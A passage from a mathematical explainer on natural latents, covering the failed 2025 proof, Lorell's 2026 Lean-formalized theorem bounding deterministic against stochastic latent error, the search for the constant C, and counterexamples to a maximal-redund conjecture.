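β log [ P(λ₁|x) / P(λ₂|x) ] = (α+β) log [ P(λ₁|y) / P(λ₂|y) ] − α log [ P(λ₁) / P(λ₂) ].

The left side doesn't depend on y, and the right side doesn't depend on x, so both sides are constant. The ratio P(λ₁|y)/P(λ₂|y) is then the same for every y, which means λ₁ and λ₂ give the same distribution for Y.

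We can merge two such values without increasing any error. The merged latent gives just as much information about Y, so it mediates just as well, and combining values can't increase a redundancy error. After all such values are merged, each value of X occurs with only one latent value, so the latent is a function of X. Its redundancy error is zero given X and at most 9ε given Y, and its mediation error is also at most 9ε.

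Wentworth and Lorell found this structure, which they called "a big and very welcome surprise", by simplifying the first-order conditions by hand. When they optimized latents numerically, the results often lacked it. They concluded that the structure appears only when one redundancy error is exactly zero, and that the resampling step was necessary.

Alfred and Jeremy's counterexamples show that resampling can multiply a redundancy error by any factor. Wentworth and Lorell had to withdraw the resampling step of their proof, and they could not repair the proof.

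### Merging isn't free

The second half of the argument has a separate problem, which a small example shows. In the discussion of the proof, a reader suggested letting X be whether a mirror is foggy, Y whether someone has goose pimples, and Λ the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell replied that merging would probably just divide temperatures into those that fog the mirror and those that don't, because a yes-or-no observable allows no other division. But that division may be worse than the original latent.

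Let X and Y be a symmetric binary pair with q = 0.11, and let Λ be X flipped with probability 0.1. All eight combinations have positive probability, as the proof requires. Λ depends on X alone, so I(Λ;Y|X) = 0, and resampling from X leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Λ differs from Y with probability 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.188, so its other errors are

I(Λ;X|Y) = h(0.188) − h(0.1) = 0.228 bits,

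I(X;Y|Λ) = h(0.188) − h(0.11) = 0.197 bits.

The total is 0.426 bits. If the second half of the proof were correct, some function of X would be at least as good as Λ on every error. Apart from relabeling, the only functions of X are the constant and the copy. The constant has a mediation error of 0.500 bits and the copy has a redundancy error of 0.500 bits, and Λ's corresponding errors are both smaller. Functions of X and Y together also have a larger total than Λ, since by the argument about the square their total is never below h(0.11), or 0.4999 bits.

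| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, seeing X | Redundancy error, seeing Y | Total stochastic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| X, flipped 10% of the time | 0.197 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.426 |
| X, flipped 10% of the time if Y agrees and 12% if not | 0.193 | 0.0003 | 0.217 | 0.410 |
| X, flipped 5% of the time if Y agrees and 50% if not | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.275 |

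Λ is already Pareto-optimal, so a poor choice of latent does not explain the failure. A classical inequality called Mrs. Gerber's lemma implies that no other latent with I(Λ;Y|X) = 0 gives more information about Y without also giving more about X. Yet both values of Λ can occur with X = 0, and they give opposite predictions about Y. Merging them makes the latent constant and raises the mediation error from 0.197 to 0.500 bits.

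The proof goes wrong when it replaces Pareto optimality with minimizing a weighted sum of the errors. The set of achievable errors is convex, so a Pareto-optimal latent minimizes some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, but some of those weights may be zero. Any latent with I(Λ;Y|X) = 0 minimizes the sum that puts all the weight on that error. In that case α and β are both zero, and the equation that should force λ₁ and λ₂ to agree about Y reduces to 0 = 0.

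The fourth row of the table shows why no other weights work for this Λ. If we flip X slightly more often when Y disagrees, the latent depends a little on Y, and the error that was zero rises to 0.0003 bits. The other two errors fall by a total of 0.0157 bits, about 50 times as much. With a change one-tenth the size, from 10 to 10.2 percent, the decrease is about 500 times the increase. The increase is proportional to the square of the change and the decrease to the change itself, so their ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks. Whatever finite weight we put on the zero error, a small enough change therefore reduces the weighted sum. Λ is the best latent only if we require that error to be zero, which amounts to giving it infinite weight.

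The algebra after that point is correct, so the merging argument holds for a latent that minimizes a weighted sum with α and β positive and γ finite. But resampling gives no reason to expect such a latent, so even a correct resampling theorem would have left a gap in the proof. The deterministic error in this example is only moderately larger than the stochastic one, so the example doesn't count against the conjecture itself.

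### Looking for another proof

After finding the flaw in the resampling step, Alfred and Jeremy spent several months trying to prove the conjecture. They studied the symmetric binary pair in detail, and the best stochastic latent they found has the form shown in the last row of the table. When X and Y agree, the latent usually takes their common value, with a small chance of error. When they disagree, it is a fair coin toss. The chance of error is the only remaining number, and it is a root of a degree-6 polynomial. Alfred and Jeremy showed that every small change to this latent makes it worse, and they believe it is the best overall.

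In one approach, Alfred and Jeremy treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Suppose a hidden coin toss selects one of two deterministic latents, and the new latent doesn't record which. KL divergence is convex, so each redundancy error of the mixture is at most the average of the two latents' errors. A proof needs the opposite bound, showing that the mixture's errors can't be much smaller than those of its parts. Some known inequalities limit how much mixing can reduce the errors, but the factors Alfred and Jeremy obtained from these inequalities could grow without limit. The approach also left out the mediation error, which isn't convex in this way.

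They still thought the conjecture was true. It holds when the errors are exactly zero, a version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence seemed to hold, and tens of hours of automated searches over two- and three-valued observables had found no ratio above about 1.82. In January 2026, they suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture "in the next year or two", and it was settled seven months later.

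### The theorem of August 2026

Lorell's theorem says that there is a number C with the following property. For any X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function Γ = f(X,Y) such that every latent Λ satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) ].

C doesn't depend on the distribution or on how many values the observables can take. Unlike the 2025 proof, the theorem doesn't require every combination of values to have positive probability. The function f doesn't depend on Λ either, because we can always choose the best of the finitely many functions of the pair. In the terms of the original bounty, if each stochastic error is at most ε, then each deterministic error is at most 3Cε.

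For Alice and Bob, the theorem removes most of the reason to worry about stochastic latents. If Alice has one with a total error of ε, she can replace it with Γ, and the inequality for two agents then gives

H(Γ|Λ_B) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ_B) + Cε

for any latent Λ_B that Bob uses. As long as Bob's latent mediates well and Cε is small, Bob can nearly work out Γ. Γ may leave out some of what Alice's original latent revealed about the observables, but the dependence it leaves unexplained is at most Cε.

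Instead of a bound on a sum, one reader wanted a theorem that kept the mediation error of Γ no larger than that of Λ and bounded only the redundancy errors. Another reader posted a counterexample found by Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic. In a symmetric binary pair, let Λ equal X one time in a hundred and otherwise be blank. With q = 0.11, the redundancy errors of Λ add up to 0.005 bits, and its mediation error is 0.495 bits. The constant latent doesn't qualify because its mediation error is slightly larger, at 0.500 bits. Any other function of the observables has at least 0.4999 bits of redundancy error, a hundred times as much as Λ. This ratio grows without limit as Λ is blank more often.

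This failure is very sensitive to the exact condition. If we let Γ have 0.005 bits more mediation error than Λ, the constant latent qualifies, with zero redundancy error. Lorell's theorem uses the sum of the errors, which allows more mediation error in exchange for less redundancy error. The reader has since been working on a weaker condition that might still treat the two errors separately.

### Writing a proof with language models

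Lorell spent about a month before the announcement experimenting with the latest language models in mathematical research. The experiments used Lean, a programming language in which theorems and their proofs are written as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The models helped translate ordinary mathematics into Lean (autoformalization) and find the proofs.

The kernel's check matters a lot for a problem like this one. Another reader spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable, another of Anthropic's models, to prove the conjecture without Lean. The model reported a similar result with a large constant. The reader didn't trust it and asked for a formal version. Over another week, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the reader gave up because they couldn't tell how much of the argument was valid.

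Lorell's first proof gave C = 1771, and later proofs have lowered it to below 7. The announcement contained no proof in prose, because the argument was "not suitable for even impolite human company". Lorell had not studied the details of the argument very carefully, and described this as both a drawback and an advantage of formalizing it in Lean.

### What readers checked

A Lean proof can be valid and still prove the wrong theorem, because the kernel will accept it even if a definition is slightly off or the code contains an extra assumption. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code carries an important signal, but AI-generated code needs some tests first. The post was partly a response to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of which included some Lean code. According to Xena, in many cases nobody had yet done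 these tests systematically.

The natural latents theorem could be tested unusually well because another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without using AI, before Lorell's announcement. That researcher proved their own version by combining Lorell's files with a small amount of code connecting the two formalizations. They then checked the proof with comparator, a tool that is harder for adversarial code to fool than Lean's ordinary checking. They could therefore accept the theorem without trusting anything a language model had written, including its account of what it had proved.

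Other readers examined Lorell's top-level statement and the definitions it depends on, and agreed that they expressed the conjecture correctly. One asked two language models, Sol and Opus, to look for exploits, and took the results as a sign that the proof was real. Someone replied that a model that reads another model's output might start to reason the same way. The independently written statement is much better evidence because it avoids this problem.

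Claude Opus 5 also reviewed the first improvement to the constant. It rebuilt the project from a clean copy (8,734 jobs) and confirmed that the code never used "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. The theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. However, the review found that although the new file proved the smaller constant, the main theorems that other code would import still had the old one.

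The worry about proving the wrong theorem was justified in a later case. A reader used GPT 5.6, a model from OpenAI, to extend the result to more than two observables, but the first Lean proof covered weak redundancy instead of the strong redundancy the reader had intended. The reader noticed the difference and later proved the strong version too.

### What is in the proof

The review by Claude Opus 5 is the most specific account of the mathematics in the early versions. It lists maximal correlation, a bilinear form, Hölder's inequality and a product of marginal distributions.

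The maximal correlation of X and Y is the highest correlation we can get by assigning a number to each value of X and each value of Y. It is zero when the variables are independent. For variables with finitely many values, it equals 1 exactly when some non-constant function of X always equals a function of Y, that is, when the component label is not constant. For a symmetric binary pair with q below one half, it is 1 − 2q, or 0.78 when q = 0.11. Unlike the component label, it changes gradually, so it is a natural measure of how nearly a pair breaks into separate blocks. In the 4-by-4 table with two blocks, moving a probability of one in a billion between blocks destroys the exact latent but leaves the maximal correlation very close to 1.

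Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors. In its general form,

E |uv| ≤ ( E |u|^r )^(1/r) ( E |v|^s )^(1/s), where 1/r + 1/s = 1.

Here, a bilinear form is an average E[u(X) v(Y)], where u and v can be any functions of the observables X and Y, respectively.

The first-order condition suggests why such tools might be useful here. If we give all three errors equal weight, the stochastic latent with the smallest total satisfies

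P(λ|x,y) ∝ [ P(λ|x) P(λ|y) ]^(2/3) / P(λ)^(1/3)

wherever its probabilities are positive. For each value of the latent, this is a function of x multiplied by a function of y, apart from the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averages of such products are what maximal correlation and Hölder's inequality control. The formula also explains the best latent for the symmetric pair. When X and Y disagree, their influences cancel and the latent is a fair coin. When they agree, it follows them more reliably than either observable alone would suggest. At q = 0.11, the latent differs from X about 10 percent of the time overall, but only about 5 percent of the time when Y agrees with X.

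None of this gives a simple explanation of why the theorem is true. After the announcement, a reader asked why such a short statement had no common-sense proof. The reader suggested that the proof might be short in the language of some missing intermediate theory, or that the conjecture itself might be somewhat unnatural. Lorell did not know, but hoped a simpler proof would help answer the question.

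There has since been some progress toward a readable proof. One contributor combined several people's work into a single Lean proof and published it with a blueprint, which lays out the proof's structure for human readers. The same contributor also wrote a prose proof for the special case where both observables are binary.

Lorell also wanted a constructive proof, which would give a method for finding Γ. The theorem guarantees only that a good function exists. For two binary observables, we can try all 15 ways of grouping the four combinations of values, but a 4-by-4 table has about 10 billion groupings, and a 5-by-5 table has more than 4 × 10¹⁸.

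## How much larger must the deterministic error be?

In the worst case, the best deterministic latent has C times the total error of the best stochastic one, where C is the smallest constant for which Lorell's theorem holds. Nobody knows the exact value of C, but it has been proven to lie between 1.948 and 7.

### From 1771 to single digits

Lorell's first bound was 1771. Claude Fable soon improved it to 698, a contributor reached 96 by late August 2026, and later proofs brought it below 7. Lorell had hoped for a bound between 2 and 5.

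These improvements matter because a large bound is uninformative for most pairs. In a symmetric binary pair, either the constant latent or a copy of X always has a total error of at most half a bit. When that error is exactly half a bit, a bound of 1771 guarantees a better deterministic latent only if some stochastic latent has an error below 0.0003 bits. This threshold rises to 0.005 bits with a bound of 96 and to 0.07 bits with a bound of 7. If C turned out to be 2, the threshold would be 0.25 bits.

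Even a factor of 7 is too loose a bound for the coin tossed in two batches of 1,000. A third batch is a stochastic latent with an error of about 0.62 bits, so the theorem guarantees a function with an error of at most 4.3 bits. The constant latent has a smaller error, 3.88 bits, and rounding the proportion of heads gives a much smaller one.

### The two-bit case

The symmetric binary pair is the best-understood example of a gap in error between the two kinds of latent. When the bits differ with probability q ≈ 0.11, the constant latent and the copy of X each have an error of half a bit, and no other function of the pair has a smaller error.

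The best stochastic latent that Alfred and Jeremy found, which is a fair coin toss when X and Y differ, is a compromise between the constant and the copy. If e is its chance of error when X and Y agree, Λ differs from X with probability

r = (1 − q)e + q/2,

and it differs from Y equally often. Someone who sees X has h(r) bits of uncertainty about Λ. Someone who sees both observables has (1 − q)h(e) + q bits, since the coin toss contributes a whole bit whenever X and Y differ. Subtracting gives each redundancy error, and a similar calculation gives the mediation error:

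I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;X|Y) = h(r) − (1 − q)h(e) − q,

I(X;Y|Λ) = 2h(r) − h(q) − (1 − q)h(e) − q.

For q = 0.11 and e = 0.05, r is 0.0995. Either observable alone leaves 0.467 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and both together leave 0.365. Each redundancy error is therefore 0.103 bits. The mediation error is 0.070 bits, which brings this latent's total error to 0.275 bits. The best function of the pair of observables has about 1.82 times that total error.

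Most of the uncertainty about Λ is noise, so under the deterministic definition its total error is 1.00 bits, twice that of the constant.

To find the best value of e, we can add the three errors and set the derivative to zero, which gives

((1 − r)/r)⁴ = ((1 − e)/e)³.

One solution is always e = ½, which makes Λ an independent coin toss with the same stochastic errors as the constant latent. Dividing out that solution leaves the degree-6 polynomial that Alfred and Jeremy obtained from Mathematica. At q = 0.11, the relevant root is about 0.051. As q increases, this root rises, reaching ½ at q = ¼. For larger q, the constant latent was the best latent of either kind that they found.

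The table gives the pair's errors over this range, as totals in bits. The last column is the ratio of the smaller of the two deterministic errors to the stochastic error.

| q | Constant | Copy of X | Noisy latent | Best e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 0.001 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.051 | 1.82 |
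| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.610 | 0.281 | 0.095 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.252 | 0.189 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The ratio has a sharp peak because the best function switches abruptly from the copy to the constant, while the noisy latent changes smoothly. Alfred and Jeremy put the peak ratio at 1.818, reached where the two functions have the same error.

They did not rule out a very different latent with a smaller error, which would make the ratio larger than 1.82, but Yu's solution of the Gray–Wyner problem for this pair probably rules it out. Apart from a fixed term, the total stochastic error is a weighted sum of I(X,Y;Λ), H(X|Λ) and H(Y|Λ), and Yu's formula gives the possible combinations of those three quantities.

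### Searching for a worse pair

The symmetric pair shows only that C is at least 1.82. To look for a larger ratio, Alfred and Jeremy first varied the probabilities of the two bits. For each joint distribution, a numerical optimizer adjusted the probabilities in P(Λ|X,Y), with Λ restricted to two values. Making the bits unfair changed the errors but did not seem to increase the ratio.

They then moved to observables with three values each. An outer loop searched for joint distributions with a large ratio using Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial. For each distribution, an inner loop searched for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic one. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but in those cases the inner loop had stopped at a poor local optimum.

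Local optima can make the ratio look too large if such a search misses the best deterministic latent, or too small if it misses the best stochastic one. The second error is harder to notice because it makes us overlook the distributions the search is meant to find. At this size, we can find the best deterministic latent without an optimizer by checking all 21,147 ways to group the nine combinations of values, but there is no finite list of stochastic latents to check.

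The figure of 1.79 must be too low. A 3-by-3 table can contain any 2-by-2 table, with the remaining cells empty, so the worst ratio for three values can't be smaller than the worst ratio for two. The search ended below 1.82, so it missed at least one worse distribution.

While developing the 2026 proof, Lorell kept seeing a value of about 1.838 in numerical tests and took the true constant C to be roughly 2. One reader doubted that 1.838 was the limit and offered to prove in Lean that C was greater than 1.9. The resulting proof shows that C is at least 1.948.

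A lower bound is much easier to prove than an upper bound, which has to cover every finite pair of variables and every latent. A lower bound takes only one pair, one stochastic latent for that pair, and a check that every function of the pair has at least 1.948 times the latent's error. The latent needn't be the best one, since a better one would only make the ratio larger.

Combining independent copies of a pair of variables can't raise the ratio of the smallest deterministic error to the smallest stochastic error. The smallest stochastic errors add up exactly, while the smallest deterministic error is at most the sum for the separate copies. With enough copies, the ratio falls toward 1. The fall toward 1 follows from Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's work on assisted common information, in which a helper and two people produce a common string from long series of draws. That string is a function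 of the two series, yet its errors per draw can come as close as we like to those of any stochastic latent. Roughly, the function picks from a prepared list a string that has the right statistical relation to both series, so the variety of the draws takes the place of random noise.

Strongly correlated Gaussian variables are a more promising place to look for a large ratio. As the correlation approaches 1, the smallest stochastic error approaches 0.62 bits. For a deterministic latent, we can round X to evenly spaced bins. If w is the width of a bin divided by the standard deviation of Y given X, the total error is approximately

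log₂ w − 2.05 + 5.21/w.

Wider bins leave more dependence between X and Y, so the first term grows. They also have fewer boundaries, so someone who sees Y is less often unsure of the bin, and the last term shrinks. The best width is about 3.6, with a total error of 1.25 bits, or 2.0 times the stochastic minimum. Rounding the average of X and Y gives about the same total error. If no other function does better, then C is at least about 2.0, because a fine enough grid of finitely many values behaves like the Gaussian pair. But this calculation compares the stochastic minimum with only one kind of function, so it doesn't prove a lower bound.

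### What a tight constant would explain

In applications, the theorem might improve on the trivial latents with a factor of 2 but not with a factor of 7. Lorell, however, wants a smaller constant mainly because we should learn much more about the structure of the problem from a nearly tight proof. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on estimates that have little to do with why stochastic and deterministic errors differ.

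This is plausible because a proof of an upper bound is a chain of inequalities, each of which can be loose. If the final constant is 250 times too large, almost every step can be loose even for the worst pair, but a nearly tight constant requires every step to be nearly an equality for that pair. The steps would then show what the worst pair looks like and which function is best for it, and they would also have to explain the abrupt switch from copy to constant in the two-bit case.

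### Can we control each error separately?

Lorell's theorem lets the deterministic latent have far more mediation error than the stochastic one it replaces. Claude Opus 5's counterexample for the symmetric binary pair, in which Λ reveals X with probability t and is otherwise blank, shows that we can't simply forbid this. The errors of Λ are

I(X;Y|Λ) = (1 − t) I(X;Y),

I(Λ;X|Y) = t h(q), and I(Λ;Y|X) = 0.

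If the mediation error may not increase, the latent cannot be constant. Every non-constant function has a redundancy error at least 1/t times that of Λ, whatever the value of q.

The deterministic error is larger because only stochastic latents can mix other latents. Λ mixes the copy and the constant by a coin toss, so changing the odds moves its errors along the line between the errors of those two. The functions of the pair have errors at only a few separate points.

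The gap would disappear if X and Y also contained a shared random number that was independent of everything else. A function could then use that number in place of the coin toss, and each observable would reveal the choice. The function's deterministic errors would equal the stochastic errors of Λ.

Opus 5's analysis included three weaker versions of separate control that this example doesn't refute. One allows a fixed η bits of extra mediation error. The constant latent then qualifies whenever t I(X;Y) is at most η, so within this family the redundancy factor never exceeds I(X;Y)/η. For q = 0.11 and η = 0.01, this limit is 50.

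We can also allow the mediation error to grow by a fixed factor k greater than 1. The constant latent qualifies when k(1 − t) is at least 1. Otherwise, the redundancy error grows by a factor of less than k/(k − 1). For example, if we allow the mediation error to double, the redundancy error at most doubles.

However, this second version fails for a different latent, Wyner's exact mediator. Its mediation error is zero, and so is any multiple of that error, so the deterministic latent would also have to mediate exactly. Take a pair with q = 0.49, which is almost independent. Wyner's mediator is a fair bit W, with X and Y each a copy of W flipped about 43 percent of the time. The total redundancy error of W is 0.028 bits. The constant latent has a mediation error of 0.0003 bits, so it doesn't qualify, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.9997 bits. That is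 35 times the error of W, and the factor grows without limit as q approaches one half. With a fixed allowance of 0.0003 bits, the constant latent would qualify here.

The third version keeps a sum but gives the mediation error a weight w:

w × mediation error + redundancy errors.

Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. For any other fixed weight, it implies a bound whose constant is at most C times the larger of w and 1/w. The nearly independent pair also rules out the stronger result of a single constant for all weights. With q = 0.49 and a weight of about 3,460, the constant latent and the copy both have a weighted error of about 1 bit, and no function does better. W has a weighted error of only 0.028 bits, because its mediation error is zero and the weight multiplies only that error. Choosing q to suit each weight shows that, for large w, the factor must be at least about 0.6√w, while the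 general bound allows it to be as large as Cw.

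## Is there always a largest shared variable?

If a pair of variables has a good natural latent, that latent is a largest shared variable for the pair. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that all other pairs have one too, in the form of an approximate maximal redund. A 2026 counterexample refutes the conjecture as they stated it, and an older argument, once completed, also refutes much weaker versions.

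### Smallest mediator, largest redund

The inequality behind the guarantee for two agents applies to any mediator and any redund. If Λ mediates between X and Y to within ε bits, and Γ has at most δ bits of entropy given X and at most δ given Y, then

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ,

so Λ nearly determines Γ. Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to the only pipe between X and Y. If some piece of information is present at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe.

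A deterministic natural latent can be either Γ or Λ in the inequality. Taking it as Γ shows that it is nearly a function of every mediator, so it is the smallest mediator, and taking it as Λ shows that it nearly determines every redund, so it is the largest redund. In the three-coin example, the mediators include X, Y and the pair (S, A), and each determines the shared bit S.

The weaker guarantee for noisy latents has the same form. If Γ's two stochastic redundancy errors are at most δ, and its noise is independent of Λ given the observables, then

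I(Γ;X,Y|Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ.

"Smallest" and "largest" could also refer to entropy. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* shows that the two meanings agree. For redunds, the proof is short if each observable alone determines the latent exactly. Let Z be the redund with the most entropy, and let Γ be any other redund. The pair (Z, Γ) is also a function of either observable, so it is a redund too and can't have more entropy than Z. Γ therefore adds no entropy to Z, so Z determines Γ.

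The post assumes that a smallest mediator exists, meaning one that is nearly a function of every other mediator. This is a strong assumption, because such a mediator must be a deterministic natural latent. A pair without a natural latent therefore has no smallest mediator.

Among exact redunds, however, the component label is always the largest, whether or not it mediates. A symmetric binary pair with q = 0.1 has no natural latent and no smallest mediator, but its largest exact redund is the constant latent. By Wyner's result, every exact mediator of that pair has at least 0.873 bits of entropy. The post calls the range between the largest redund and the smallest mediator the region of real tradeoffs. Within it, adding entropy to a latent can reduce the mediation error only by increasing the redundancy errors. An exact natural latent exists when the range is a single point.

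### The conjecture of May 2025

The constant latent is a disappointing answer for a pair of bits that agree nine times in ten. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a largest redund that would take approximately shared information into account. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, they conjectured that for any X and Y, and any ε, there is a latent Ω that satisfies

I(Ω;X|Y) ≤ Cε and I(Ω;Y|X) ≤ Cε,

I(Γ;X,Y|Ω) ≤ Cε for every Γ with redundancy errors of at most ε,

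H(Ω|X,Y) ≤ Cε.

The first line makes Ω a redund. The second makes it maximal, since any other redund adds little information about the observables once Ω is known. The last makes it nearly a function of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell hoped for a constant C of about 2 or 3 and wanted the bound to hold for both large and small ε.

A proof would have earned $500, and another $500 for settling their earlier bounty problem, which asked whether a stochastic natural latent guarantees a deterministic one. To see the connection, let Λ be a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε. Λ is a redund, so Ω contains nearly everything it reveals about the observables. The mediation error of Ω then satisfies

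I(X;Y|Ω) ≤ I(X;Λ|Ω) + I(X;Y|Λ,Ω)

≤ Cε + I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Ω|X)

≤ (3C + 1)ε.

In the last step, H(Ω|X) = I(Ω;Y|X) + H(Ω|X,Y) ≤ 2Cε. The same bound holds for H(Ω|Y), so Ω would be a deterministic natural latent. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell cut the total prize to $500 because they had claimed the other half themselves with the proof that later failed. Lorell's 2026 theorem gives the deterministic latent without a maximal redund.

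The conjecture would also have made natural latents easier to compute numerically. They expected it to be the starting point for a new version of their Telephone Theorem, which is about the information that survives a long chain of noisy steps.

One reader suggested building Ω by combining all the redunds into a single variable. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this was the natural starting point and said it works in the exact case. But the errors of approximate redunds add up. If Γ₁ and Γ₂ each leave ε bits of uncertainty for someone who sees Y, the pair can leave 2ε bits, and a thousand redunds can leave 1,000ε. The conjecture could be true only if some other construction always avoided this accumulation.

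### A string that is sometimes missing

Grisha Pochuev (2026) found a pair, X and Y, for which no construction avoids it. X is a string of n random bits. Y is blank with probability ε and is otherwise a copy of the whole string.

Each bit of the string is a redund with small enough errors. X determines the bit, and Y determines it unless Y is blank, so the redundancy errors are 0 and ε. Ω must therefore contain nearly all the information in each of the n independent bits. If Ω is a copy of X, its redundancy error given Y is nε, which exceeds Cε when n > C.

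To refute the conjecture, we must show that every other choice of Ω fails too. Suppose that Ω meets the conditions with some fixed C. By maximality, Ω leaves at most Cε bits of uncertainty about any given bit, so the best guess of that bit from Ω is wrong with probability at most Cε/2. These wrong guesses might all occur when Y is blank, which happens only with probability ε. Ω could then be of little use for guessing the string in those cases, and the error of nε would disappear.

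The redundancy condition for someone who sees X prevents this. That person already knows the string, and all that Y can add is whether it is blank. Ω must therefore reveal very little about whether Y is blank. Let a be the probability of a wrong guess when Y is blank. If a is much larger than the overall probability of a wrong guess, then a wrong guess is strong evidence that Y is blank, and someone who knows the string can see that the guess is wrong. Through these wrong guesses alone, Ω reveals at least

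ε ( a log₂(2/(Cε)) − 1 )

bits about whether Y is blank. This can't exceed Cε, so

a ≤ (C + 1) / log₂(2/(Cε)).

This bound tends to zero as ε shrinks, so Ω almost always gives the correct value of each bit even when Y is blank. Someone who sees the blank knows nothing about the string, so they would learn nearly n bits from Ω. Y is blank with probability ε, so the redundancy error is close to nε. A seven-bit string with ε = 10⁻¹² is enough to break the bound for C = 3.

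The argument never uses the requirement that Ω be nearly a function of the observables, so Pochuev points out that the counterexample is stronger than necessary. It rules out every fixed pair of constants for redundancy and maximality, even for noisy Ω.

However, it rules out only bounds proportional to ε. Ω = Y is the best of the simple choices here. The table compares it with some others for n = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the most uncertainty that Ω leaves about any one bit of the string.

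| Ω | Redundancy error, seeing X | Redundancy error, seeing Y | Most uncertainty about one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| First bit of X | 0 | ε | 1 bit |
| Copy of X | 0 | 1,000ε | 0 |
| Copy of Y | 21ε | 0 | ε |

For any pair of observables, a copy of Y satisfies the maximality condition. Once Y is known, a redund Γ can reveal only I(Γ;X|Y) more bits about the observables, and that is at most ε by definition. The only difficulty is the redundancy error of the copy, H(Y|X). In Pochuev's pair, X leaves uncertain only whether Y is blank, so this error is

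h(ε) ≈ ε ( log₂(1/ε) + 1.44 ),

however long the string is. The multiple of ε grows from 8 at ε = 0.01 to 41 at ε = 10⁻¹². The error still tends to zero with ε, so a conjecture that allowed errors of about ε log₂(1/ε) would survive this example.

The copy of Y also mediates exactly between X and Y, so it is a deterministic natural latent with total error h(ε). No latent for this pair can have a total error of at most a fixed multiple of ε for all n and ε, because the inequality for noisy redunds would make it the maximal redund that Pochuev ruled out. This doesn't conflict with Lorell's theorem, which assumes a latent that mediates well, because the single bits in Pochuev's example are good redunds but poor mediators.

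### Many noisy bits

A reader of the 2025 post had earlier proposed a different, stronger counterexample. It starts from what the reader called "toxic" shared information, which can't be separated from information that belongs to only one of the observables. In the suggested example, X and Y are a symmetric binary pair. A copy of X captures everything the two bits share, but it also includes some of the noise that distinguishes X from Y.

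Now let X and Y each consist of n bits, where the pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) are symmetric binary pairs, independent of each other. If ε = h(q), each Xᵢ is a redund, because X determines it and Y leaves h(q) bits of uncertainty about it. These n redunds are independent, and a maximal redund has to contain most of the information in all of them, so the reader expected its redundancy error to grow in proportion to n.

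The reader knew that this argument had a gap, because it did not rule out a latent that retains nearly all the shared information but hardly any of the noise. The reader thought it "intuitively obvious" that no such latent could exist, but expected a proof to be tedious and gave it low priority. They posted an attempted proof by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, after only a quick look.

A result by Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran supplies most of what is missing. The completion below combines it with the reader's example, though neither source draws the conclusion. Suppose that each redundancy error of Ω is at most K bits, where K can be any fixed number. Let Ωᵢ consist of Ω together with all the pairs before the i-th one:

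Ωᵢ = (Ω, X₁, Y₁, ..., Xᵢ₋₁, Yᵢ₋₁).

We can treat Ωᵢ as a latent for the i-th pair alone. The chain rule splits I(Ω;X|Y) into n terms, one for each pair. Because the pairs are independent, each term is at least the corresponding error of Ωᵢ:

I(Ω₁;X₁|Y₁) + ... + I(Ωₙ;Xₙ|Yₙ) ≤ I(Ω;X|Y) ≤ K.

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran use this step to prove that the regions of independent pairs add up. The same bound holds with X and Y exchanged, so the two redundancy errors, summed over all the Ωᵢ, total at most 2K. At least one Ωᵢ therefore has redundancy errors that total at most 2K/n. By making n large, we can get an Ωᵢ whose redundancy errors are as close to zero as we like.

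A latent with no redundancy error can reveal nothing about a symmetric binary pair, because the component label is constant whenever q is above zero. An approximate version of the connected-component argument shows what happens when the error is small. We compare the distribution of Ωᵢ given Xᵢ = 0 with its distribution given Xᵢ = 1. Since Yᵢ = 0 can occur with both values of Xᵢ, we can move from one distribution to the other by way of Yᵢ = 0. Each move changes the distribution only slightly, by an amount that depends on the redundancy errors and on how rare the combination is. Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence, then gives

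I(Xᵢ;Ωᵢ) ≤ 2 √(K ln 2 / n) ( 1/√q + 1/√(1−q) ).

For any fixed K and q, the right-hand side tends to zero as n grows. Ω contains no more information than Ωᵢ, so Ω also reveals almost nothing about Xᵢ, leaving nearly a full bit of uncertainty. But Xᵢ is one of the redunds that a maximal redund has to contain.

For example, if q = 0.01, each Xᵢ is a redund with an error of 0.081 bits. Suppose we allow Ω a redundancy error of 1 bit for each observable, more than twelve times as large. With 34,000 pairs, there must be some bit about which Ω reveals at most 0.1 bits, leaving at least 0.9 bits of uncertainty. If C were 3, the conjecture would allow at most 0.24 bits of uncertainty.

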